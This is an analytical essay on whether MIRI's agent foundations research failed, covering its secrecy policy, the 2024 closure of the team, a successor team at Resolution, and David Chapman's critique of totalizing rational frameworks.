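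Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that friendly AI required solving such problems. He suggested building machines that pursue what people would have pursued if they had thought for longer, and that leave people in control in the meantime. Wei Dai said that every design would raise its own hard problems, in this case how to formalize "thought longer". Christiano answered this kind of objection by saying that people can often achieve something without being able to define it formally. If he was right, it matters much less for safety that MIRI never finished, but it still matters for closure, which concerns whether decisions can be stated formally.

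The evidence that Vassar made this prediction is Taylor's account, which gives no text or date for it. He was well placed to make it because he was president of the institute from 2009 to 2012, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. But Taylor was collaborating with him around 2017, when she reached her own pessimistic conclusion, so one can't treat the two judgements as independent.

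### Secrecy

In 2017 MIRI began new research that it mostly kept private, while continuing its published agent foundations agenda. Staff on the new projects wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to test their intuitions about minds. They also looked for new foundations for machine optimization that would be easier to understand and direct than gradient descent, the method that trains modern AI systems. Soares thought good engineers could contribute to this work, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

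In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless someone decided to release them, partly because he worried that publishing them could speed up AI. Some discoveries, such as interval arithmetic, don't carry this risk. It puts an upper and a lower bound on the result of each calculation, which makes computing more reliable but no faster. Probability theory, however, was central to the development of machine learning. Soares couldn't predict which of these MIRI's discoveries would resemble, so he preferred to wait. He also reported that researchers had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private.

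Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and evaluate researchers, get useful criticism from outsiders, and show donors that the work deserved their money. He still predicted that the policy would significantly speed up research overall, and he wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". But at the end of 2020, MIRI reported in its strategy update limited progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017, and its research leaders turned much of their attention to finding better ones. By MIRI's own account, the undisclosed research was a disappointment, though this doesn't show that the published agenda, which Taylor's essay discusses, also failed.

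Taylor says that around 2017, as MIRI grew more secretive internally, she came to think its technical research would likely fail. In her 2021 post she recalls a rule that researchers shouldn't ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Soares defended a different kind of secrecy in 2018, arguing that researchers could now share ideas with colleagues first and consider the dangers only before sharing them more widely. A ban on asking colleagues about their work would defeat that purpose.

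Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but had misunderstood some of their conversations. He praised her research, including quantilizers, which are agents that choose at random among the better actions instead of always taking the one that scores highest. He remembered the secrecy rules growing out of the researchers' own wish to do closed work. He said they kept debating how much each project could hide, and that he told them to come to him if they had trouble so that they could get back to research. Taylor remembered leadership announcing the policy at a meeting. She objected, and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards.

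Other readers defended secrecy between colleagues. One pointed out that armies and intelligence agencies routinely tell people only what they need to know, to limit the damage when somebody makes a mistake. Taylor accepted that MIRI might have had reasons to hide the content of a project, but the rule against asking hid only who was working on a secret one. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying what it was, which would have told an outsider almost nothing about AI. This is a strong argument against the rule as she describes it, but weaker evidence about the research as a whole. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on similar theory, was also troubled by the rule but thought that MIRI had definitely produced some valuable public research.

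Abram Demski, who stayed on the Agent Foundations team until it closed, supports Taylor on the effect of secrecy. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) writes that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research, and his impression is that this slows it down significantly, though he knew that some people at MIRI disagreed. He also found it hard to see how secret work would do any good. People at MIRI thought that something would happen if they came up with something good enough, but it was unclear to him what. He still thinks that some work should be secret, mainly work on dangerous AI capabilities.

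Soares's forecast and Demski's verdict rest on personal experience, and neither could compare MIRI with a similar institute that published everything. Demski's experience is more relevant to the long run because he had years of it, while Soares was generalizing from retreats and a policy that had just begun. Secrecy also makes it harder for anyone else to settle the matter. In 2018 Soares said he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as its goals. He promised a paper "eventually", but said he wasn't putting much time into writing papers.

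Even so, secrecy can explain only part of what happened to agent foundations, because the team kept publishing. In 2020, for example, Scott Garrabrant published his theory of Cartesian frames, which treats the boundary between an agent and its environment mathematically. Taylor's forecast came true, but the problems were so hard that it probably would have come true without the secrecy.

### The end of the team

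In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team. As AI advanced rapidly, they had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results "within the relevant ...". MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or turning it into an independent group whose restricted funding MIRI would administer, but decided it was best to part ways. By then MIRI was concentrating on persuading governments and the public to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

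This explanation is about time, and it doesn't imply that the problems are insoluble or the method wrong. A team that thinks its problems will take another thirty years has a reason to carry on if it expects superintelligence in forty years, and a reason to stop if it later comes to expect it in ten, even if nothing about the mathematics has changed. The decision does show that Soares and Yudkowsky didn't think the team was close to finishing, since a team one year from the end could have ignored the new forecast. But a solution can be thirty years away because the problem is hard, because the method is poor, or because too few people are working on it, and readers can't tell from the newsletter which of these reasons applied.

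Taylor doesn't claim that the problems are insoluble either. When a commenter asked in what sense the project had failed, she answered that MIRI had cut the team and that very few people were still working on the problems. She thought some of them might be solved in multiple decades, which would be too late for the many people involved who expected superintelligence sooner. Demski's experience is also evidence against treating MIRI's decision as a judgment of the work's value. Several people inside and outside MIRI told him he should keep doing roughly what he had been doing.

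Another commenter thought the program had gone well. The commenter wrote that it is hard for about ten people to reliably do groundbreaking science and philosophy over about ten years, and that MIRI had done far better than one would naively expect, especially since the project's natural leader was unable to manage it. This is compatible with everything Taylor says about the outcome, because a team can exceed reasonable expectations and still get nowhere near its goal, and a hundred person-years is very little for four problems of this kind. But the comment does make "failed" sound harsher than the record deserves.

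"Unambiguously" is therefore right about MIRI, which set out to develop a theory in time to make advanced AI safe, came to expect that it wouldn't, and stopped trying. The word is too strong for the agenda itself, which is a list of questions that other people can take up.

### The work at Resolution

In 2026, Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat joined Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni on a new team at Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to automate research on AI alignment. Gillen writes that the team will continue in the spirit of the one at MIRI, and that it plans to hire more experienced researchers soon and interns and junior researchers later.

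In 2024 Taylor said she didn't see "push harder on doing agent foundations" as something people were trying to do. That was a reasonable description of the months after the MIRI team broke up, although her essay mentioned Orthogonal, a small organization still working on agent foundations. It is no longer accurate, but the change is easy to exaggerate. Resolution's $160 million grant is for the whole organization, and the new team began with five people, about half the commenter's estimate for MIRI.

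Besides the work on concepts that builds on condensation, the team is studying trust and legitimacy and looking for better foundations for game theory. The trust project follows on from Demski's earlier research on tiling agents. In 2024 he described that research as his main program and said it amounted to asking when one intelligence can trust another. An agent creating a more intelligent successor can't predict in detail what the successor will do, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. People who build advanced AI are in the same position. These projects overlap with MIRI's old agenda, but they aren't a plan for closing the framework.

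Gillen agrees with much of the reasoning for ending the MIRI team. He thinks this work, like most work on AI safety, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. He still sees value in adding to the knowledge that alignment will need. He also wants the team to be motivated by curiosity, since many of its questions have long interested philosophers, economists and mathematicians. A theory that arrived too late to make AI safe could still answer those questions and close some of the gaps on Taylor's list.

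The team also hopes to use AI to speed up its research. If AI systems did most of the work, thirty years of research might take only a few. Gillen isn't sure how much they will help. That may depend on which part of the work is slow. An AI system that is good at proving theorems is most useful once someone has stated the right theorem, and Soares thought in 2018 that stating the problem precisely was a large part of the work. Before he joined, Gillen also worried that Resolution's work on automation might make AI more capable in general and so leave less time for the research. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid work that does this, but he says joining doesn't mean he endorses everything else the organization does.

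## Three explanations of the failure

Taylor compares three explanations of why MIRI did not complete the framework. The first is that totalizing frameworks fail in general, whoever works on them. The second is that Yudkowsky's framework was mostly right, but recruiting analytically strong people from science and technology was the wrong way to complete it. The third is that the framework was mostly wrong, so a replacement would need different starting ideas.

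### Do totalizing frameworks always fail?

Taylor takes the general claim from David Chapman, who has a doctorate in artificial intelligence from MIT and writes an online book called Meaningness. In its chapter *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, he uses "rationality" for systematic, formal methods of thinking and acting, which range from the very formal, such as mathematical logic, to the barely formal, such as a to-do list. Chapman thinks these methods are hugely valuable. He rejects rationalism, by which he means any belief system that exaggerates their power, for instance by claiming that they are sufficient for every purpose or that one master method guarantees the best result.

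He did not develop this critique mainly with Yudkowsky in mind. In posts on X that predate Taylor's essay, he gave logical positivism, an early twentieth-century philosophical movement, as his prototype of rationalism. He also said that much of the LessWrong community's best work was meta-rational in his sense.

Chapman contrasts rationality with reasonableness, the ordinary ability to act in ways that make sense and are likely to work. In *Meta-rational practices* (2024), he gives the example of an employee who is late because of a bus drivers' strike. The excuse works without any formal rule because everyone involved understands that people should arrive on time, that catching the next bus wouldn't have helped, and that the strike wasn't the employee's fault. A manager could still dispute any of these points.

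Meta-rationality is the skill of working out how to use reasonableness and formal methods together in a particular situation. Chapman imagines a team with a tidy mathematical model of a new disease. The measures against the disease are horrifying, and religious opposition to them is growing, but the model omits this opposition because nobody can put a number on how strong it will become. Calculating more carefully within the model won't help, since its predictions could be wrong by any amount. The team must instead ask whether a rougher, qualitative version of the model could still guide action.

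Chapman argues that no one can write down a formal method for making such judgments because of what he calls nebulosity, the vagueness and fluidity of the world at human scale. His example in *Rationalism's responses to trouble* is that whether there is water in the refrigerator depends on why you care. The water in an eggplant's cells is no use to someone who wants a drink, but it might matter to someone studying how food dries out. A formal rule needs definite terms, so before using it a person has to judge whether those terms fit the situation and the purpose. A second rule for making that judgment would also need definite terms, and someone would have to judge whether those fit.

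*Making meta-rationality available*, a post on Chapman's newsletter, describes a software team that had this trouble choosing a framework. One candidate was the fastest, another was the most stable, and a third had the best support. After two weeks of argument, the leader picked one with a random number generator. A decision theorist could reduce the choice to arithmetic once the team had assigned weights to speed, stability and support, but deciding on those weights was the whole difficulty, which makes this a small case of value loading.

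Part of Chapman's claim is true by definition. He says that any job a definite method can do belongs to rationality, so a piece of meta-rationality stops counting as meta-rational once someone formalizes it. The substantive part is that some meta-rationality will always remain.

People make these judgments with their brains, so if thought is computable, as Yudkowsky assumes, some algorithm makes them. Chapman considers this objection in *A first lesson in meta-rationality*, a Meaningness post about Bongard problems. These are visual puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule that separates six pictures on the left from six on the right. The rule might concern size, curvature, gravity or almost anything else. Chapman answers that he uses "system" to mean, roughly, a set of rules that a person could consciously follow and that would fit in a book weighing less than ten kilograms. The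 algorithm for a human mind is probably far too large and strange for that. Since nobody can write it down, we have to act "for now" as if this kind of reasoning were not systematic.

LessWrong readers have disagreed about Chapman's use of "system". One complained that he uses the word to mean a system that a human could carry out, while another thought this practical meaning was the better default. In *When engineering gets 100% meta-rational* (2026), Chapman is confident that nothing in principle prevents computers from being meta-rational.

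Even with that concession, a framework that filled a library could be closed, because Taylor's definition sets no limit on the size of a formal statement. But a working program would not be enough on its own. A computer might make excellent judgments about disease models without anyone being able to state what made them excellent, and a closed framework would have to include that statement.

Chapman has a better argument against closure in *What they don't teach you at STEM school*. People who use a formal system can plan for the unknowns it describes, such as an uncertain parameter or a shortage of computing power, but not for a distinction that its vocabulary lacks. More computation within the system doesn't help. Solomonoff induction partly answers this argument for beliefs, because it considers every computable way of predicting the data, including ways that use concepts no one has thought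 of. It has no counterpart for goals, so Chapman's argument is strongest there, where ontology identification and value loading were already unsolved problems for the framework.

Chapman also makes a technical objection to treating probability theory as an extension of logic, arguing that it doesn't determine how evidence about one case should change someone's confidence in a generalization. For example, a biologist might come to think there is a 30 percent chance that a particular animal has two genetic mothers. The probability that every animal has exactly one can then be at most 70 percent, but the axioms don't determine how far below 70 percent it should be. A critic on LessWrong replied that the axioms don't determine the probability of simple combinations such as "A and B" either, so generalizations pose no special problem.

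The critic is right about that, and a Bayesian would add that a complete set of starting probabilities settles both cases. But the answers then depend on how those probabilities are chosen. In *The probability of green cheese*, Chapman doubts that any way of choosing them is both rationally justifiable and practically feasible, and he thinks this rules out probability theory as a universal account of rationality. Closure requires only that the choice be justifiable, not that it be feasible. Solomonoff's weights were meant to justify the choice, though they still depend on a choice of machine.

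Chapman sometimes draws a broader conclusion than "for now" suggests. When a reader wrote that there is no one system to rule them all, Chapman called this the essence of his critique and added that even many systems in combination could never fully grasp reality. Taylor accepts that practical rationality currently involves reasonableness and meta-rationality, but she takes this as a claim about the frameworks people have now rather than a universal truth.

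Her caution is justified, because MIRI's failure says very little about totalizing frameworks in general. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the general claim makes failure certain, and that if the claim is false an attempt like MIRI's still had a 90 percent chance of failing. Someone who began with a probability of 50 percent for the general claim should then move to

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53.

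On the same assumptions, that person would need to see 21 independent failures to reach 90 percent. If MIRI's chance of failing had been only 50 percent, a single failure would raise that person's probability to about 67 percent. Taylor's remark that the failure to build friendly AI is uninformative also applies to the failure to complete the philosophy, which was no surprise if Wei Dai and Vassar were right about small teams.

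The pattern of MIRI's results is slightly more informative than the failure alone. The team made its clearest progress on logical uncertainty, a problem inside mathematics, and much less on goals that refer to things in the world. We would expect this if Chapman is right, but also if researchers simply solve the cleanest problem first, so his general claim has to rest on the argument from nebulosity.

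Chapman's own positive account is also unfinished. One commenter on Taylor's essay thought Chapman made a convincing case that the Sequences' promise of quick, general rationality was bound to fail, but complained that he kept hinting at a fruitful alternative without revealing it. Chapman says he abandoned the central part of his book on meta-rationality in about early 2025, when the project proved larger than he had expected and drew less interest. A year later he was thinking of starting again. This damages his position less than MIRI's unfinished theory damages MIRI's, since he never promised completeness and maintains that no technical manual for meta-rationality is possible. But people who give up on closure still have no finished account of what to do instead.

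### The right framework and the wrong strategy

The commenter who objected to condemning a whole worldview for one institute's record thought most of that worldview was roughly right but still incomplete. The commenter traced the project of reducing the world to mathematics to the ancient Greek atomist Democritus, or at the latest to the 1936 invention of the Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer. On this view, MIRI's ten years are a short part of a long and productive history.

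The framework's age supports it less than the commenter supposed, because if people have been working on it since Democritus, they have also had that long to close it. Reduction to mathematics has often succeeded in particular subjects, but closure would require it to succeed for every real decision. The comparison with 1936 is fairer, because problems such as logical uncertainty are hard even to state without a theory of computation, and very few people have worked on them since.

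Another commenter also thought that most of the premises were correct. This commenter attributed the failure to people underestimating how hard it is to reach useful conclusions from premises alone, without empirical results, and failing to scale down from an ideal reasoner to a real one. The laws of quantum mechanics, for example, determine how a protein folds, but biologists discovered the shapes of proteins by observation rather than by calculating from those laws.

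This doesn't explain why the framework isn't closed, because closure doesn't require the computation to be feasible. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with unlimited computing power would still need to know which calculation to do.

The comment is more convincing about logical uncertainty, which exists only because reasoning takes time and computation, and about MIRI's own research, because the researchers also had to reason from bare premises. They were trying to derive a theory of agents mostly by mathematics, with few experiments that could reveal their mistakes. If that was the mistake, the framework may be sound and MIRI's way of working on it was at fault, which is close to Taylor's second explanation. The commenter also thought that friendly AI mostly doesn't need philosophical progress, which would make the failure less worrying but doesn't explain it.

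Taylor mentions social problems as another possible cause. Secrecy at MIRI may have contributed, though it can explain only part of the outcome. She doesn't try to measure how much such problems contributed, which would be difficult with only one institute to study.

The best evidence that the strategy was at fault would be someone succeeding with a different one. In 2024 Taylor saw few people acting as if this were the relevant explanation. She thought Orthogonal came closest among organizations. She also thought her own writing on MIRI's topics showed some interest in it, although her work was moving toward a wider range of philosophy and away from closure. The newer team at Resolution is only a partial test because, apart from its hope of using AI to speed up the research, it is too similar to MIRI's team.

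### A different starting point

If the framework was mostly wrong, someone could try to write new Sequences on other foundations. Taylor had met people who wanted this, but she saw no opportunity for it in 2024. She argues that Yudkowsky did not have to persuade his readers to take Bayesianism and VNM utility theory seriously, because those ideas already circulated among elite scientists and engineers, and the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* discussed them. She thinks too few ideas now have such credibility for anyone to build a totalizing framework out of them.

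She attributes this partly to social changes. Fewer people believe in meritocracy, neoliberalism or much of science, and fewer think apolitical technical thinking is the right thing to do. Postmodernism, which she describes as a general critique of grand narratives, has reached more of the scientific elite, and those who resist it spend more of their effort countering it. The AI risk movement has shifted much of its attention from technical research to politics, and much of its remaining technical work from agent foundations to deep learning experiments.

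Taylor supports these claims unevenly. The textbook is good evidence that the older ideas were respectable when Yudkowsky was writing, and MIRI's move from agent foundations to politics is an example of the shift in AI safety. She offers no surveys or examples to show that trust in science and meritocracy has declined or that postmodernism has spread. Chapman has a similar impression. In Meaningness, he sees ominous signs that powerful people no longer agree on the value of rationality, and he blames the misuse of rational methods for the replication crisis, in which many published scientific findings turned out to be false. The crisis gives people a reason to trust science less, but it doesn't show how many do.

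Even if Taylor is right about the climate, a new framework that struggled to find readers might still be true. A mathematician can prove a theorem about agents without believing in meritocracy. Unpopularity could still slow the work, since a framework that tries to cover everything needs many contributors who find its starting ideas plausible enough to spend years on.

A commenter offered the physicist David Deutsch as a counterexample. Deutsch has built a totalizing framework mostly from the universality of computation and Karl Popper's ideas about explanation. Popper thought that knowledge grows when people propose bold theories and try to refute them, and he denied that evidence makes theories probable. Deutsch's framework is therefore a real alternative to Bayesianism based on respectable ideas, and it is some evidence against Taylor's claim that the materials are lacking. But he developed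 it well before 2024, so it doesn't show that someone could start one now. It also comes no closer to closure, because Popper's method is to criticize theories, which doesn't turn a decision into a calculation.

The commenter tailcalled blamed a different assumption, that the world is mostly homogeneous. Tailcalled said people in this tradition hoped to derive everything from coherence and contact with the world, and expected that becoming very good at one part of it would give them easy entry to the rest. In tailcalled's view, the world is mostly varied and looks uniform only because it is easier to get people to agree about things that everyone can see.

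Someone asked what "homogeneous" meant, and tailcalled's answer didn't make it clear to them. Another commenter tried to help by suggesting that skill in one field rarely carries over to another. Learning to spot forged paintings, for example, won't help anyone win a boxing match. The commenter noted an apparent exception in AI systems trained to predict the next word, which had learned tasks as different as playing Minecraft and proving theorems. Tailcalled replied that these were minor tasks and that the training data contained plenty of examples of them. That reply is weak for theorems, because a proof of something new can't be copied from an example.

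The questioner accepted that each field needs its own tricks, but argued that people discover those tricks through coherence and contact with the world, as the success of science shows. Tailcalled said that this assumes contact with every field, when most people have contact with only a few, and gave farming, war and chip manufacturing as examples of fields most people have no contact with. The questioner answered that farming is not a separate reality, since anyone can watch farmers, try their methods and run experiments. Tailcalled asked whether a person who knows physics would therefore know how to run a company.

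The questioner and tailcalled were mostly talking about different things, so both can be right. The questioner was defending a method of learning, and tailcalled was attacking the idea that knowledge already learned will transfer. Suppose a world has a thousand fields, each of which takes a thousand bits of information to describe. If one set of laws covers them all, a person who learns one field has learned them all. If the fields have nothing in common, that person still has 999,000 bits to learn, though the same method of learning may work for every field. Solomonoff induction is defined for both worlds but needs far more data in the second. A varied world therefore weakens the hope that a reader of the Sequences could quickly become more capable at everything, but it doesn't prevent closure.

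### What Taylor recommends

Taylor thinks it would be premature to form a new paradigm. Useful ideas about agency might come from people who experiment with deep learning systems and try to understand them, or from reading old philosophers such as Kant, as Popper did. In the meantime, she considers wider interdisciplinary study reasonable for intellectually ambitious people.

This advice doesn't require her to choose between the explanations. If no framework can cover everything, a person needs to know several fields and judge which one applies. If the framework was sound but the recruits were too much alike, people with broader training might do better. If the framework needs new foundations, they will have to come from outside it. The advice is also much less definite than what it replaces. MIRI could give a new researcher a list of open problems, while someone studying more widely has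 to decide what to read and how to tell whether it is helping.

Between July 2025 and January 2026, Taylor published essays on theism, consciousness, the measurement of intelligence and the mathematics of quantum mechanics, a range as wide as she recommends. "Towards plausible moral naturalism" appeared on 17 July 2025, less than a year after she declared executable philosophy a failure, and "A philosophical kernel: biting analytic bullets" followed on 15 August. The first essay is about whether moral naturalism can be made plausible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), moral naturalism is usually the view that moral facts exist and are natural facts.
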